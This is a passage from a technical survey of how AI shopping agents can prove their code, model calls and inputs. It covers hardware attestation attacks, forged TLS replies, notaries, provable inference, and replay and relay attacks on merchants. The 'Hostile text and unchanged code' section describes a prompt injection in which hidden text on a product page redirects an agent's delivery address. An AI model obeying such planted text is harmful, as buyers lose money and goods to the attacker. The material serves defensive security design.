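The verifier accepts the output only if the hash is correct and the flag is 1. This holds even if an attacker controls all the device's other software. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues formally verified the circuit's logic.

APEX's hardware ensures that the output came from the program's run. In TDX or SEV-SNP, the hardware signs whatever data the software in the TEE submits, so the link between the program and its output is only as reliable as the program. But an AI agent couldn't run under APEX's rules, because it waits for network replies and works for minutes at a time, and APEX rejects any run during which an interrupt occurs. Server processors also lack APEX's circuit. An agent's payment code should therefore be small and separate, and should request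 a report for each result as its last step.

### Attacks on the attestation key

All of these remedies assume that only the hardware can use the attestation key. Three attacks published in 2025 undermined that assumption, and a fourth followed in 2026:

| Attack | Equipment | Affected hardware | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX | The SGX attestation key |
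| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 dollars | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| BadFuse (2026) | None, software only | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | The root seed of AMD's attestation keys |

The 2025 attacks require access to a server's motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) gives the equipment costs for the first two and reports that WireTap could expose confidential transactions on blockchain networks built on SGX, including Phala and Secret Network. Chuang, Seto and colleagues assembled their equipment from second-hand parts. According to their paper, *TEE.fail*, earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars.

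TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for agents because it works on current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certifying key from an Intel machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign reports containing any measurement, for programs running outside any TEE.

An attacker who has such a key no longer needs to steal an agent's signing key. The attacker writes a laptop agent without a cap, generates a new key pair, and signs a report that contains the registered measurement and the new public key, so the merchant's check passes. Attesting every order does not help, because the attacker can sign a report for each one.

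A key service makes this worse because an attacker who sends it a forged report with an approved measurement receives the agent's real signing key and the key to its stored data. Chuang and colleagues report that they broke TDX's guarantees for all applications that rely on dstack. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer's graphics card as their own, so two applications appeared to run on protected hardware when they did not.

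If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker needs to compromise only one such processor, anywhere. The attacker could buy a server and attack it without needing physical access to the agent's machine.

Chuang and colleagues showed that attackers can also extract secrets directly from a TEE. They extracted a private key from a Secret Network node without attacking the attestation system, then used it to get the master key that protects all the network's confidential contracts.

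### AMD's version-linked keys

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) presents an attack that requires full control of the host's software and firmware but no physical access. TEEs are supposed to withstand an attacker with that level of control.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware. In simplified form, each processor holds a secret root seed $s_{255}$ and computes

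$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i).$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives only $s_v$ and derives its attestation key from it. Someone who breaks version 8 can hash its seed to get the seeds for versions 7, 6 and so on, but cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 9. A verifier who insists on version 9 is therefore safe from the flaw in version 8. The scheme fails if somebody obtains $s_{255}$, because all the other seeds can be computed from it.

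Shen and Qin obtained the root seed on an EPYC Milan processor, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, so requiring the latest firmware no longer protects a merchant. AMD had listed one of the flaws they used in a 2021 bulletin, without technical details. The safest response for a merchant is to refuse reports from this generation of processors. Shen and Qin make no claim about later generations.

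### When the operator owns the server

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the protection they promise. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 document on the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to issue an official vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the same position to newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same answer to an attack like Battering RAM. However, what the manufacturers protect against is partly their choice. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates as an extra precaution against another attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

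The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank worries about hackers and other customers, and the cloud company guards the building. Even in this case, KU Leuven, the university of several of the Battering RAM researchers, notes that maintenance staff or a government could access a motherboard without leaving a trace.

Merchants often want protection from the agent's own operator. If the laptop agent's operator keeps the server in their own office, they have unlimited time with the motherboard and a financial motive. Such an operator can now defeat attestation with about 1,000 dollars and some skill. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain services use TEEs so that users need not trust the operator, and let anyone with a valid report join. They showed that a malicious operator in one such service, BuilderNet, which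 handles millions of dollars a month, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

A fix will take new hardware, because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change this with an update. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its recent processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but that mode does not stop an attacker who only reads the memory traffic. Sakurai notes that SGX on consumer processors resisted this class of attack, but that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

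A verifier can instead check who manages the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organization such as a cloud company signs a certificate for the unique ID of each processor it manages. The verifier compares the ID in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds. A forger who uses a key from their own processor, wherever it is, fails the comparison because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to that processor.

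Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud companies. Another design uses a separate security chip, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members vote on additions. A dstack application's contract can also restrict the agent to named machines.

These schemes replace trust in the operator with trust in whoever signs the certificate. If the operator certifies a server in their own office, the certificate gives the merchant no useful assurance. The merchant needs a certificate from an independent company that is not colluding with the operator. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines.

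### What attestation costs

TEEs are cheap to run compared with zkVMs, and fast enough for language models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200 graphics cards, running each test with protection on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they also report the bad ones:

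| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One card, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Model with 229 billion parameters, four cards | About 1.5% |
| The same model, eight cards | About 3% |
| One card, standard software | 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight cards | 10 to 13% |

The slowdown comes mainly from communication, since the cards compute as fast as before. Each instruction that the processor sends to a card takes about 12 microseconds longer because the two encrypt it. In a synthetic test that sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made a step 2.4 times as long. When the software sent the whole step as one package, the slowdown shrank to 4%. The extra 12 microseconds per instruction account for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds that protection added to each step in the slower case.

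Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the machine takes. They also say the technology protects against someone with physical access, but TEE.fail contradicts this for the Intel part of their system.

A confidential graphics card can fill the largest gap in an agent's program commitment, which is the model itself. If the operator runs the model locally, the measured code can check a hash of the model's weights before loading them, so the evidence covers the model and not just its name. The verifier then needs a report for the processor, a report for the graphics card, and proof that the two devices belong to the same machine.

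Checking attestations in a smart contract is harder than checking them in the merchant's own software. A developer in the discussion of *ERC-8004* warned that verifying one can easily exceed Ethereum's gas limit, and recommended checking them in batches off the chain. Marlin uses a verifier program that itself runs in a TEE. The contract checks that program's attestation once. The program then checks the agents' reports and signs the results, so the contract only has to check a signature, which costs 3,000 gas with Ethereum's built-in function. The verifier program's key is now the weak point, because anyone who copies it can approve any agent with a signature that the contract will accept.

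## Inputs and model calls that come from outside the proven program

A proof of execution does not stop the host from choosing what the program reads, including false prices. When the language model runs on another company's servers, its replies also reach the orchestration code as data from the network. Those replies determine what the agent buys and from whom, so a host that fabricates them controls the agent, within whatever limits the code enforces.

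Agents usually reach models and shops over TLS. A TLS transcript proof is evidence that certain data came from a named web server over TLS. An important difference between the two main ways of producing this proof is who holds the connection's keys.

### Why a client can forge a TLS response

In the current version, TLS 1.3, a connection works roughly like this:

1. The client sends a key share $X = g^x$ and the server sends $Y = g^y$. Each keeps its exponent secret.
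2. The server signs the handshake, including both shares, with the secret key that matches its certificate.
3. Both sides compute $g^{xy}$ and derive the same traffic keys from it.
4. The server encrypts its response with a traffic key and attaches an authentication tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without that key.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the server's signature covers the handshake and that both endpoints derive the traffic keys. The response carries only a tag, which either side could have computed. The client can rely on the tag because it knows it didn't write the response, but no one else can, since the client could have written it.

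BAID checks the connection inside the zkVM. The host records the session and supplies the transcript and the session keys as private inputs. The server's name $S$ and a hash $H(d)$ of the response $d$ are public. According to Lin and colleagues, the program then does four things before it uses the response:

1. It checks that the server's certificate leads to a trusted authority and names $S$.
2. It derives the session keys from the handshake.
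3. It decrypts the response and checks the authentication tag.
4. It hashes the response and compares the result with $H(d)$.

They conclude that an attacker cannot forge the data without breaking TLS. That is true of someone on the network between the agent and the server, who doesn't have the keys. The host does have them, and can proceed as follows:

1. The host opens a genuine connection to the model provider, asks anything at all, and keeps the signed handshake and the traffic keys.
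2. It writes its own reply $d'$, which recommends a worn-out laptop from a friend's shop for 1,999 dollars.
3. It encrypts $d'$ with the server's traffic key and computes a valid tag.
4. It gives the program this altered transcript and the hash $H(d')$.

All four checks pass, and the proof of execution is genuine. BAID's threat model includes such a host, but Lin and colleagues name no third party who could stop it. Their detailed list of checks also omits the server's signature on the handshake, although they mention "server signatures" in their security analysis. If the program really doesn't check that signature, the host wouldn't even need to contact the provider, since certificates are public.

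An agent that keeps its session keys inside a TEE avoids the problem as long as the hardware keeps them secret. Otherwise, someone other than the host has to hold part of each key.

### A notary that holds part of the key

VET, the framework of Grigor and colleagues, uses TLSNotary, an open-source system in which a second party, the notary, takes part in the connection. It relies on multi-party computation, a technique that lets two parties compute a result from their combined secrets without showing each other those secrets. The steps are:

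1. The host opens a connection to the server, and the notary joins in the handshake. Each ends up with only a share of the session keys. The server sees an ordinary client.
2. The host and the notary jointly encrypt the request and process the response. Only the host learns the plaintext.
3. When the session ends, the notary signs a short commitment to the transcript.
4. The host shows the verifier the parts that matter and hides the rest, such as the API key it uses to pay for the model.
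5. The verifier checks the notary's signature, the server's identity and the disclosed parts.

The host can no longer forge a reply, because it can't compute a valid tag without the notary's share. The notary can't read the conversation and, according to Grigor and colleagues, doesn't learn which server the host contacted.

A genuine response could still belong to the wrong request. VET's verifier therefore also checks the request and the response against two functions that the Agent Identity Document specifies, one for building the request and one for reading the response. It accepts an output only if the output matches the value extracted from the authenticated response.

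The same idea would repair BAID. The program in the zkVM could check the notary's signature on the transcript and then process the reply as before. The notary's public key would have to be part of the program or the registered configuration. Otherwise the host could supply its own key and act as the notary.

A TEE proxy is an alternative to a notary. The agent sends its requests through a program in a TEE, which forwards them and signs a record of the exchange. This is faster, but the proxy handles everything in plaintext, so a hardware flaw would expose prompts and API keys as well as allow forgeries. Grigor and colleagues recommend this approach for public data such as price feeds.

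### What VET guarantees

VET assumes that a malicious host can't break standard cryptography or collude with the outside services listed in the identity document. The host can still delay or suppress outputs, because VET doesn't guarantee that a result will arrive.

An agent's proof consists of separate proofs for its language model (the core) and for each tool. The composition theorem states which attackers the whole can withstand:

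$$\mathrm{Adv}_A = \mathrm{Adv}_{Core} \cap \bigcap_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathrm{Adv}_t.$$

Here $\mathrm{Adv}_{Core}$ is the set of attackers that the core's proof system resists, $\mathrm{Adv}_t$ is the same for tool $t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools. If a verifier accepts a false output and the transcript is consistent, at least one component proof must be a forgery. With $n$ component proofs, each forgeable with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of this happening is at most $n\varepsilon$, which stays negligible.

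The theorem covers only attackers in the intersection of the sets, so an agent is only as secure as its weakest component. Suppose a notary attests to the model's replies and a TEE proxy attests to the prices. An attacker who can extract the proxy's key from the hardware is outside one of the sets, so the theorem doesn't apply, however secure the notary is. This attacker can't alter the model's replies directly but can feed the model whatever prices will produce the reply they want.

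The theorem also offers limited assurance about spending limits, because VET counts a tool call as authentic if the model really requested it. If the model requests a payment of 2,600 dollars for a laptop, a notarized transcript proves the request, but nothing proves that the orchestration code that should have blocked the payment ran correctly. An operator could turn the spending check into a tool and attach a proof of execution to it. BAID, by contrast, proves that the check ran but not that the model's reply was real, so a merchant who cares about both needs both kinds of evidence.

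### What notarization costs

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five hosted models, each with a 500-byte request and a reply of about one kilobyte. The multiples in the table compare each method with a direct call.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarized, first call | Notarized, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
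| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

The paper reports that notarized model calls typically take less than three times as long as direct calls, but by the 32nd call, four of the five models exceeded that ratio. The figure fits better as an average over a session, because 32 notarized calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 4.2 seconds each, or 2.3 times as long as direct calls.

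The overhead grows because each request to the model resends the whole conversation, and a larger connection takes the notary and the host longer to set up. Setup adds more delay with a faster model, because less of it can overlap with the wait for the model's response. Opening one long connection in advance was worse, because it took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages and then ran out of capacity. The faster design prepares a fresh connection, slightly larger than the last, during the current call.

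The self-hosted notaries carried at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and a long negotiation or a few product pages could reach that limit. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarizing older messages. But the summary becomes part of the agent's memory, so the model call that writes it also needs a transcript proof. Otherwise, the host could use the summary to rewrite the conversation.

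VeriTrade is a trading agent built to test the whole design. It gets prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and submits the trade to an exchange with evidence for each step. The market data goes through a TEE proxy. For the model calls, both methods were tested over 20 runs each, and a decision took 4.20 seconds with the proxy and 5.80 seconds with a notary. VeriTrade uses the notary for these calls because the prompts and the API key are secret. Both times are short compared with the minutes that BAID's proofs take, so a notary would add relatively little delay for an agent that proves its payment code in a zkVM.

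### Stolen notary keys, old replies and chosen replies

The notary signs with a secret key, so the original weakness now applies to the notary. Anyone who steals that key can sign conversations that never happened, for every agent that relies on the notary. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing the role among independent parties or running the notary in a TEE. Running it in a TEE made a 32-call session 12% longer.

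The operator also chooses the notary named in the identity document. Two of the three notaries in the tests belonged to the researchers. That is fine for measuring speed, but a merchant should refuse an agent whose operator runs its notary.

VET does not protect against old evidence. A host could save a notarized price from a day when laptops were cheap and present it a month later, and the signature would still be valid. Including a timestamp, or a random number the merchant has just chosen, in the request or the notary's statement would expose this.

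Choosing among genuine replies is harder to prevent. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the model recommends the friend's overpriced shop 5% of the time. A host that asks 60 times will get that recommendation at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95,$$

and can throw away the other transcripts. Each proof is honest on its own. For this reason Grigor and colleagues claim only that outputs are authentic, and treat an agent that its host cannot influence as a goal for later work.

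### Proving the model's own computation

A transcript proof shows that a reply came from a particular server address, but the provider's claim is the only evidence of which model wrote it. In VET's speed tests, RedPill hosted the GPT-4o endpoint, so a transcript of those calls would identify RedPill's server, not OpenAI's.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without the customer noticing, such as routing requests to a smaller model under load, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting off part of the conversation or returning a cached answer to a similar question. None of this changes the model's name in the agent's identity document, and VET assumes that providers do none of it.

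The alternative is to commit to the model's weights, as the registry already does for the program, and to prove that those weights produced the reply. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues judged that such proofs were feasible only for models up to about the size of GPT-2. Within a year, two systems had produced them for much larger models.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives its main measurements. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, tested a second system, also called Sable, on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

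| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics card | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
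| Time to verify | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable. Anthropic measured against a standard serving program on eight cards, while Solberg measured against an engine written for the same model. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, and its throughput implies that a batch would take nearly four minutes.

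Even so, proving has become much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model. Proving software that runs on ordinary processors is still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, took almost nine minutes on 32 threads.

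Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If the laptop agent made five such calls before ordering, the proofs would cost about 32 cents and occupy one card for nearly eight minutes. That is a reasonable price for checking a 1,900-dollar purchase, but not for checking every message an agent sends.

#### Integer models

A proof needs exact arithmetic. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, and the order in which a graphics card adds them can slightly change the result. A single rounding difference can change a token and every token after it. Both systems therefore prove an integer-only version of the model, and a provider has to serve that version to prove its replies.

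The integer and floating-point versions of a model sometimes choose different tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model and the original agreed on the next token 86.3% of the time. The integer model also predicted text slightly worse, although integer versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

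Song avoids the integer model by proving random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics card. At the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. The check is strict enough to catch a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model, but much too loose for a payment, where one changed token can add a zero to a quantity. Song lists small changes to the output among the attacks the system does not try to stop.

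By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply but accepts choices other than the top one. An order consists of many tokens, so a merchant would need the optional mode and should know how far the accepted tokens can depart from the model's top choices.

Sable covers the whole reply, including where the model stops. It also computes the model's random choices from a seed that depends on a number chosen by the client. The same prompt then gives the same answer, so a host can't keep rerunning it until it gets a result it likes. The host can still try slightly different prompts unless the verifier has fixed the prompt too.

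#### Joining the model's proof to the program's

The model's proof would still have to be linked to the proof of the orchestration code. The neatest way is to verify the model's proof inside the zkVM, as BAID does with the proof of the previous turn. Sable's verifier computes 4.2 million hash steps for a 4,096-token proof. Solberg has built only the first part of a system that would compress this work. Until that system is complete, the merchant has to check the model's proof separately, which requires the prompt. For the laptop agent, the prompt is the buyer's conversation.

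Sable's proofs also gradually reveal the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs a reader could reconstruct them. That doesn't matter for models with public weights. A company with secret weights would need something like FlashProve, and according to Ticong, Anthropic has announced no plan to build it into its Claude services. For agents that call a commercial model, transcript proofs are the practical option for now.

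### The face check in BAID

BAID's operator check has the same weakness as its TLS check, because the host supplies the data and can submit the stored template as the fresh capture. The neural network that turns the camera image into numbers is also outside the proof.

Lin and colleagues don't describe any defence against an attacker who makes a new proof from an old picture of a face, although their threat model includes an attacker who manipulates the machine's inputs. Their security analysis covers four attacks: substituting code, replaying proofs, fabricating data from outside services, and creating or impersonating agents. They don't describe a test that a living person is present or a way for the camera to sign its pictures. Recursion doesn't help either, because the attacker's proof is new.

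The link between the template and the registry is also unclear. In the main text, the program loads the template from the "verified configuration", but the configuration check comes after the face check. As published, the face proof's public values are the similarity threshold, the user's ID and the result, with nothing about the template. The face proof could output a hash of the template, which the configuration proof would compare with the template in the registered file. This would close the gap, but someone who had stolen that file would still pass.

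Rejecting perfect matches would not stop the attacker, who could add a little noise. If the template has length 1 and the attacker adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.3, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.96,$$

which looks like an ordinary photograph of the same person. A photograph of the owner from the internet would probably work as the capture as well.

A better defence is a camera that has its own secret key and signs each new picture together with a random number from the verifier. The program would then check the signature and run the neural network itself, which would make the proof much slower. The camera's key would be another key that could be stolen, but a device in the owner's pocket is harder to reach than a file on a rented server. Storing the face template in a file that the host can read is a poor choice because the owner can't replace a stolen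 face the way they can replace a stolen key.

### Hostile text and unchanged code

An attacker can take control of the agent by writing to it even if the code is the registered code, a notary vouches for every connection, the model's weights match a published commitment, and the real owner is at the camera.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. A seller could add a line in tiny print to a product page, telling shopping assistants that the customer has moved and wants delivery to a warehouse in another city. The purchase might then go like this:

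1. The agent fetches the page, and a transcript proof shows that the seller's server really sent it.
2. The model reads the page and replies with an order for a 1,950-dollar laptop and the warehouse's address. A second proof shows that the reply is genuine.
3. The orchestration code reads the order, finds that 1,950 is below 2,000, and pays.
4. The proof of execution verifies against $C_P$.

The program didn't change, so neither did its hash. The proven statement $P(x) = y$ is true, but the input $x$ contains the attack. The transcript proof even certifies that the hostile text is authentic. Song explicitly says that a proof of inference can't cover the truth of outside tools' output.

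Lin and colleagues say that checking the operator's face prevents "command injection attacks", by which they mean orders from a stranger. Their threat list doesn't mention orders that arrive inside a web page while the rightful owner is using the agent, and the face check would pass in that case.

The host can use the same method without hiding anything. It can type a message in the buyer's name telling the model exactly what to answer, send it over a notarized connection, and receive a genuine reply. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people can steer models toward arbitrary outputs. The host's reply would still meet their requirement that an output come from a real run of the agent. The program could refuse any request that the buyer hasn't signed. BAID goes part of the way, since the owner signs a credential describing the task and its limits, but the individual messages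 in a conversation are unsigned.

A commitment still helps against injection when the code, not the model, makes the decision. If the program takes the delivery address from the registered configuration and ignores any address in the model's reply, the seller's hidden line has no effect, and the merchant can verify that the program works this way. A list of approved shops protects in the same way. A limit per order is weaker, because without an overall budget, hostile text could cause the agent to place ten orders of 1,950 dollars, and the code would approve every one.

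## What a thief with the signing key can still do

Lin and colleagues claim that BAID prevents code substitution "even if keys are compromised", because an attacker with the agent's private key still cannot produce a proof for a malicious program $P'$ that passes against the registered $C_P$.

The claim is correct if the verifier requires a proof and checks it against the right commitment, and the proof system has no flaws. But a thief with the key can still go to a merchant who doesn't ask for proofs, run the registered program on inputs of their own choosing, or reuse a proof that the agent produced honestly. Whether these attacks work depends on what the merchant checks besides $C_P$.

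### The acceptance rule

Suppose the laptop agent sends an order $y$ to a merchant named $r$. The merchant has just given the agent a nonce $n$, a random number meant for one use. The hash of the agent's state was $h_{t-1}$ before the order and is $h_t$ after it. The merchant should accept the order only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent's public key $pk$ and commitment $C_P$ come from its registry entry as it stands now, and the entry is active.
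2. The agent signed the order together with the other values:

$$\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}\big((y, r, n, h_{t-1}, h_t),\, \sigma\big) = 1.$$

3. The registered program produced the order, and the proof's public values include all of the same items:

$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(vk,\, C_P,\, (r, n, h_{t-1}),\, (y, h_t),\, \pi\big) = 1.$$

4. The name $r$ is the merchant's own, the merchant issued $n$ and has not accepted it before, and $h_{t-1}$ is the latest state on record for this agent.

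The merchant then marks $n$ as used and enters $h_t$ as the latest state in the record that all the agent's merchants share.

The verifier that Lin and colleagues describe applies only part of this rule. It checks the proof against $C_P$ and checks the credential that the owner signed, but they mention no nonce or recipient. The credential contains a task ID and a validity period, so a merchant could refuse to accept the same task twice, though they don't describe such a check. They also list no public key for the agent among the fields of its contract, so a merchant who wanted to verify the agent's signature would have to find the key elsewhere.

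Each part of the rule blocks a different attack:

| If the merchant leaves out | This attack works again |
|---|---|
| The signature | Anyone with a copy of the program can act as the agent |
| The proof | The thief runs any program, or none, and signs the result |
| The current registry entry | The thief uses a key or program that the owner has withdrawn |
| The order, in the proof | The thief attaches the proof of a 900-dollar order to a 9,000-dollar order |
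| The recipient | An order meant for one shop works at another |
| The nonce | The same order buys a second laptop |
| The previous state | A host runs the agent twice from one state and spends the same budget twice |

A thief with the signing key can sign any message and so change any value that only the signature protects, so the order, recipient, nonce and previous state have to be in the proof. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) treats this as necessary for stopping replays. If a proof is not tied to its nonce, an attacker can present it again with a fresh one. When a system combines a proof with a hardware attestation, an attacker could also pair a fresh attestation with an old proof unless both use the same nonce and expire together, according to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026).

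The protocol that Suzuki describes appears to let the holder of the signing key reuse a proof. The agent signs a step number, and the Solana program checks it, but the proof doesn't include it. By the published equations, an agent whose memory is all zeros keeps it that way if its input is also zero, so the state hash is the same before and after the step. The key's holder could therefore generate one proof and submit it at every step from then on, with a new signature each time. This is harmless here because nothing depends on that agent's output. But if a shopping agent's state stayed the same after a purchase, the key's holder could use one proof to buy any number of laptops.

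### Four attacks on the laptop agent

If the merchant checks only signatures, the original code substitution attack works even when a program commitment is registered. The thief can spend until the account is empty or the owner revokes the key. The thief can also, in one transaction, empty an ordinary blockchain account that the key controls, because the network checks only the signature on a transfer.

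If the merchant requires proofs and the thief runs a program without the cap, the proof fails against the registered $C_P$ and the merchant rejects the order. Lin and colleagues had this attack in mind, and their defence works against it. To get the order accepted, the thief would have to exploit a flaw in the zkVM, such as the missing constraints that researchers have found in several zkVMs.

The thief can instead run the registered program. Getting a copy is often easy, because operators who want auditors to check the hash publish the source code and build instructions. The thief fakes a conversation in which the buyer asks for a particular laptop from the thief's own shop. The laptop need not exist. Its price is 1,999 dollars, which is under the 2,000-dollar limit, so the program pays. The signature is valid, and so is the proof, because the registered program did produce this order from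 these inputs.

The cap therefore limits each order but not the total. At the speeds Lin and colleagues measured, one laptop takes about 86 seconds to prove the two opening checks and a single turn. It could then place about 41 orders an hour, worth roughly 82,000 dollars at the cap, and a thief with ten machines could place ten times as many. A monthly budget of 4,000 dollars would limit the thief to two such orders a month, if the budget is part of the agent's recorded state.

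Restricting the inputs that the program accepts also helps. As with prompt injection, the program could accept only approved shops or buyer-signed requests, provided that the buyer's key is on another device. Suzuki's economic extension, a version of the agent that pays for each step from its own account, also restricts inputs. An oracle, an outside party that supplies data to a blockchain program, signs the agent's input at every step, and the proof includes the oracle's public key. The Solana program compares that key with the registered one, and it rejected Suzuki's test proof that used an unregistered oracle. In these runs the operator held both the agent's key and the oracle's, so the oracle was not independent. An independent oracle would stop a thief who had only the agent's key from inventing inputs.

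An attacker can also reuse genuine evidence from the agent, even without the key. In a replay, the attacker records an order for a 1,900-dollar laptop and sends the same order, signature and proof to the merchant again. Lin and colleagues present recursion as their defence against replay, but it only links the turns within one conversation. The chain starts with the face and configuration checks, and they describe nothing that ties it to one purchase, so a second copy of the whole conversation is as valid as the first.

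The merchant can detect the copy only by remembering past nonces. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which describes a protocol for attesting programs in TEEs, defines two properties for formal verification: the verifier accepts evidence only with a nonce that it issued itself, and it never accepts the same nonce twice. An attacker can still resend old messages, but the verifier will reject them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) uses the identifier of a declared action instead of a nonce. The signature on each piece of evidence covers that identifier and an expiry time, so nobody can present evidence for one purchase as evidence for another.

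A nonce does not stop a relay, in which the attacker passes messages between two honest parties:

1. The attacker starts a purchase at a real shop, enters their own delivery address and receives the shop's nonce.
2. The attacker's website offers the same laptop to the buyer's agent and passes on the shop's nonce as its own.
3. The agent decides to buy and returns an order, a signature and a proof, all of which contain the nonce.
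4. The attacker forwards everything to the real shop, which charges the buyer and ships the laptop to the attacker.

The evidence is new and the nonce is correct. But if the proof also contains the recipient's name, that name will be the attacker's website, so the real shop will refuse the proof. Putting the delivery address in the order would also block this version of the attack.

The agent has to get the recipient's name from a reliable source, since a website can pose as any shop to a language model. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the software that runs the agent takes the name from the live TLS connection, and the model cannot supply it. Each key also works with only one service, so a thief who copies the key for one shop cannot use it at another.

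Some relays do no damage. Suzuki notes that anyone can copy a complete step and submit it before the agent does, but the result is only the step the agent had already authorized. The signed message also omits the Solana program's address, so someone could register the same agent under a second program and replay its first step there. This would only copy an honest state, but Suzuki plans to add the address anyway.

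A more troublesome omission in the economic extension is that the proof for registering an agent does not cover the oracle's key. Someone who copies the proof can register the agent first, with their own oracle, and the owner's registration then fails. The attacker can't act as the agent or take its money, but the owner can't use that identity.

### Why the proof needs a secret beside it

In Suzuki's design, the signature prevents outsiders from impersonating the agent, even if they have a perfect copy of its neural network. Because the operator holds the key and could quietly replace the network while keeping the agent's identity, the design also includes a commitment to the network's weights. Suzuki describes this as complementary to BAID's commitment to the code.

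In one experiment, Suzuki submitted a valid proof for a disposable agent's next step but signed the step with a different key, and the program on Solana's test network rejected it. The program accepted the same proof when Suzuki submitted it with the right signature.

A proof alone shows only that somebody ran the registered program, which anyone can do if the program is public. BAID's verifier doesn't check an agent signature, so only the owner's signed credential and the configuration file, whose hash must match the registry, keep strangers out. Both are stored on the agent's machine, and Lin and colleagues suggest that owners may publish some credentials. The configuration file therefore works much like a secret key, but it is hard to replace because it contains the owner's face template.

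VET, the framework of Grigor and colleagues, does even less to keep strangers out, because none of its verifier's checks on a notarized reply depends on a secret that only the operator has. Someone with the identity document, the functions it names and their own account with the model provider could apparently run the same agent and produce outputs that pass those checks. This may be acceptable for an agent that settles disputes by a published procedure, since one correct run is as good as another. But an agent that spends a particular person's money also has to show that it is acting for that person.

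The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related gap. A zero-knowledge proof that some code satisfies a safety property does not show that the agent a verifier is dealing with runs that code. The acceptance rule closes this gap by requiring a proof about the order itself, made for this merchant and nonce.

### Blocking a payment or discovering it later

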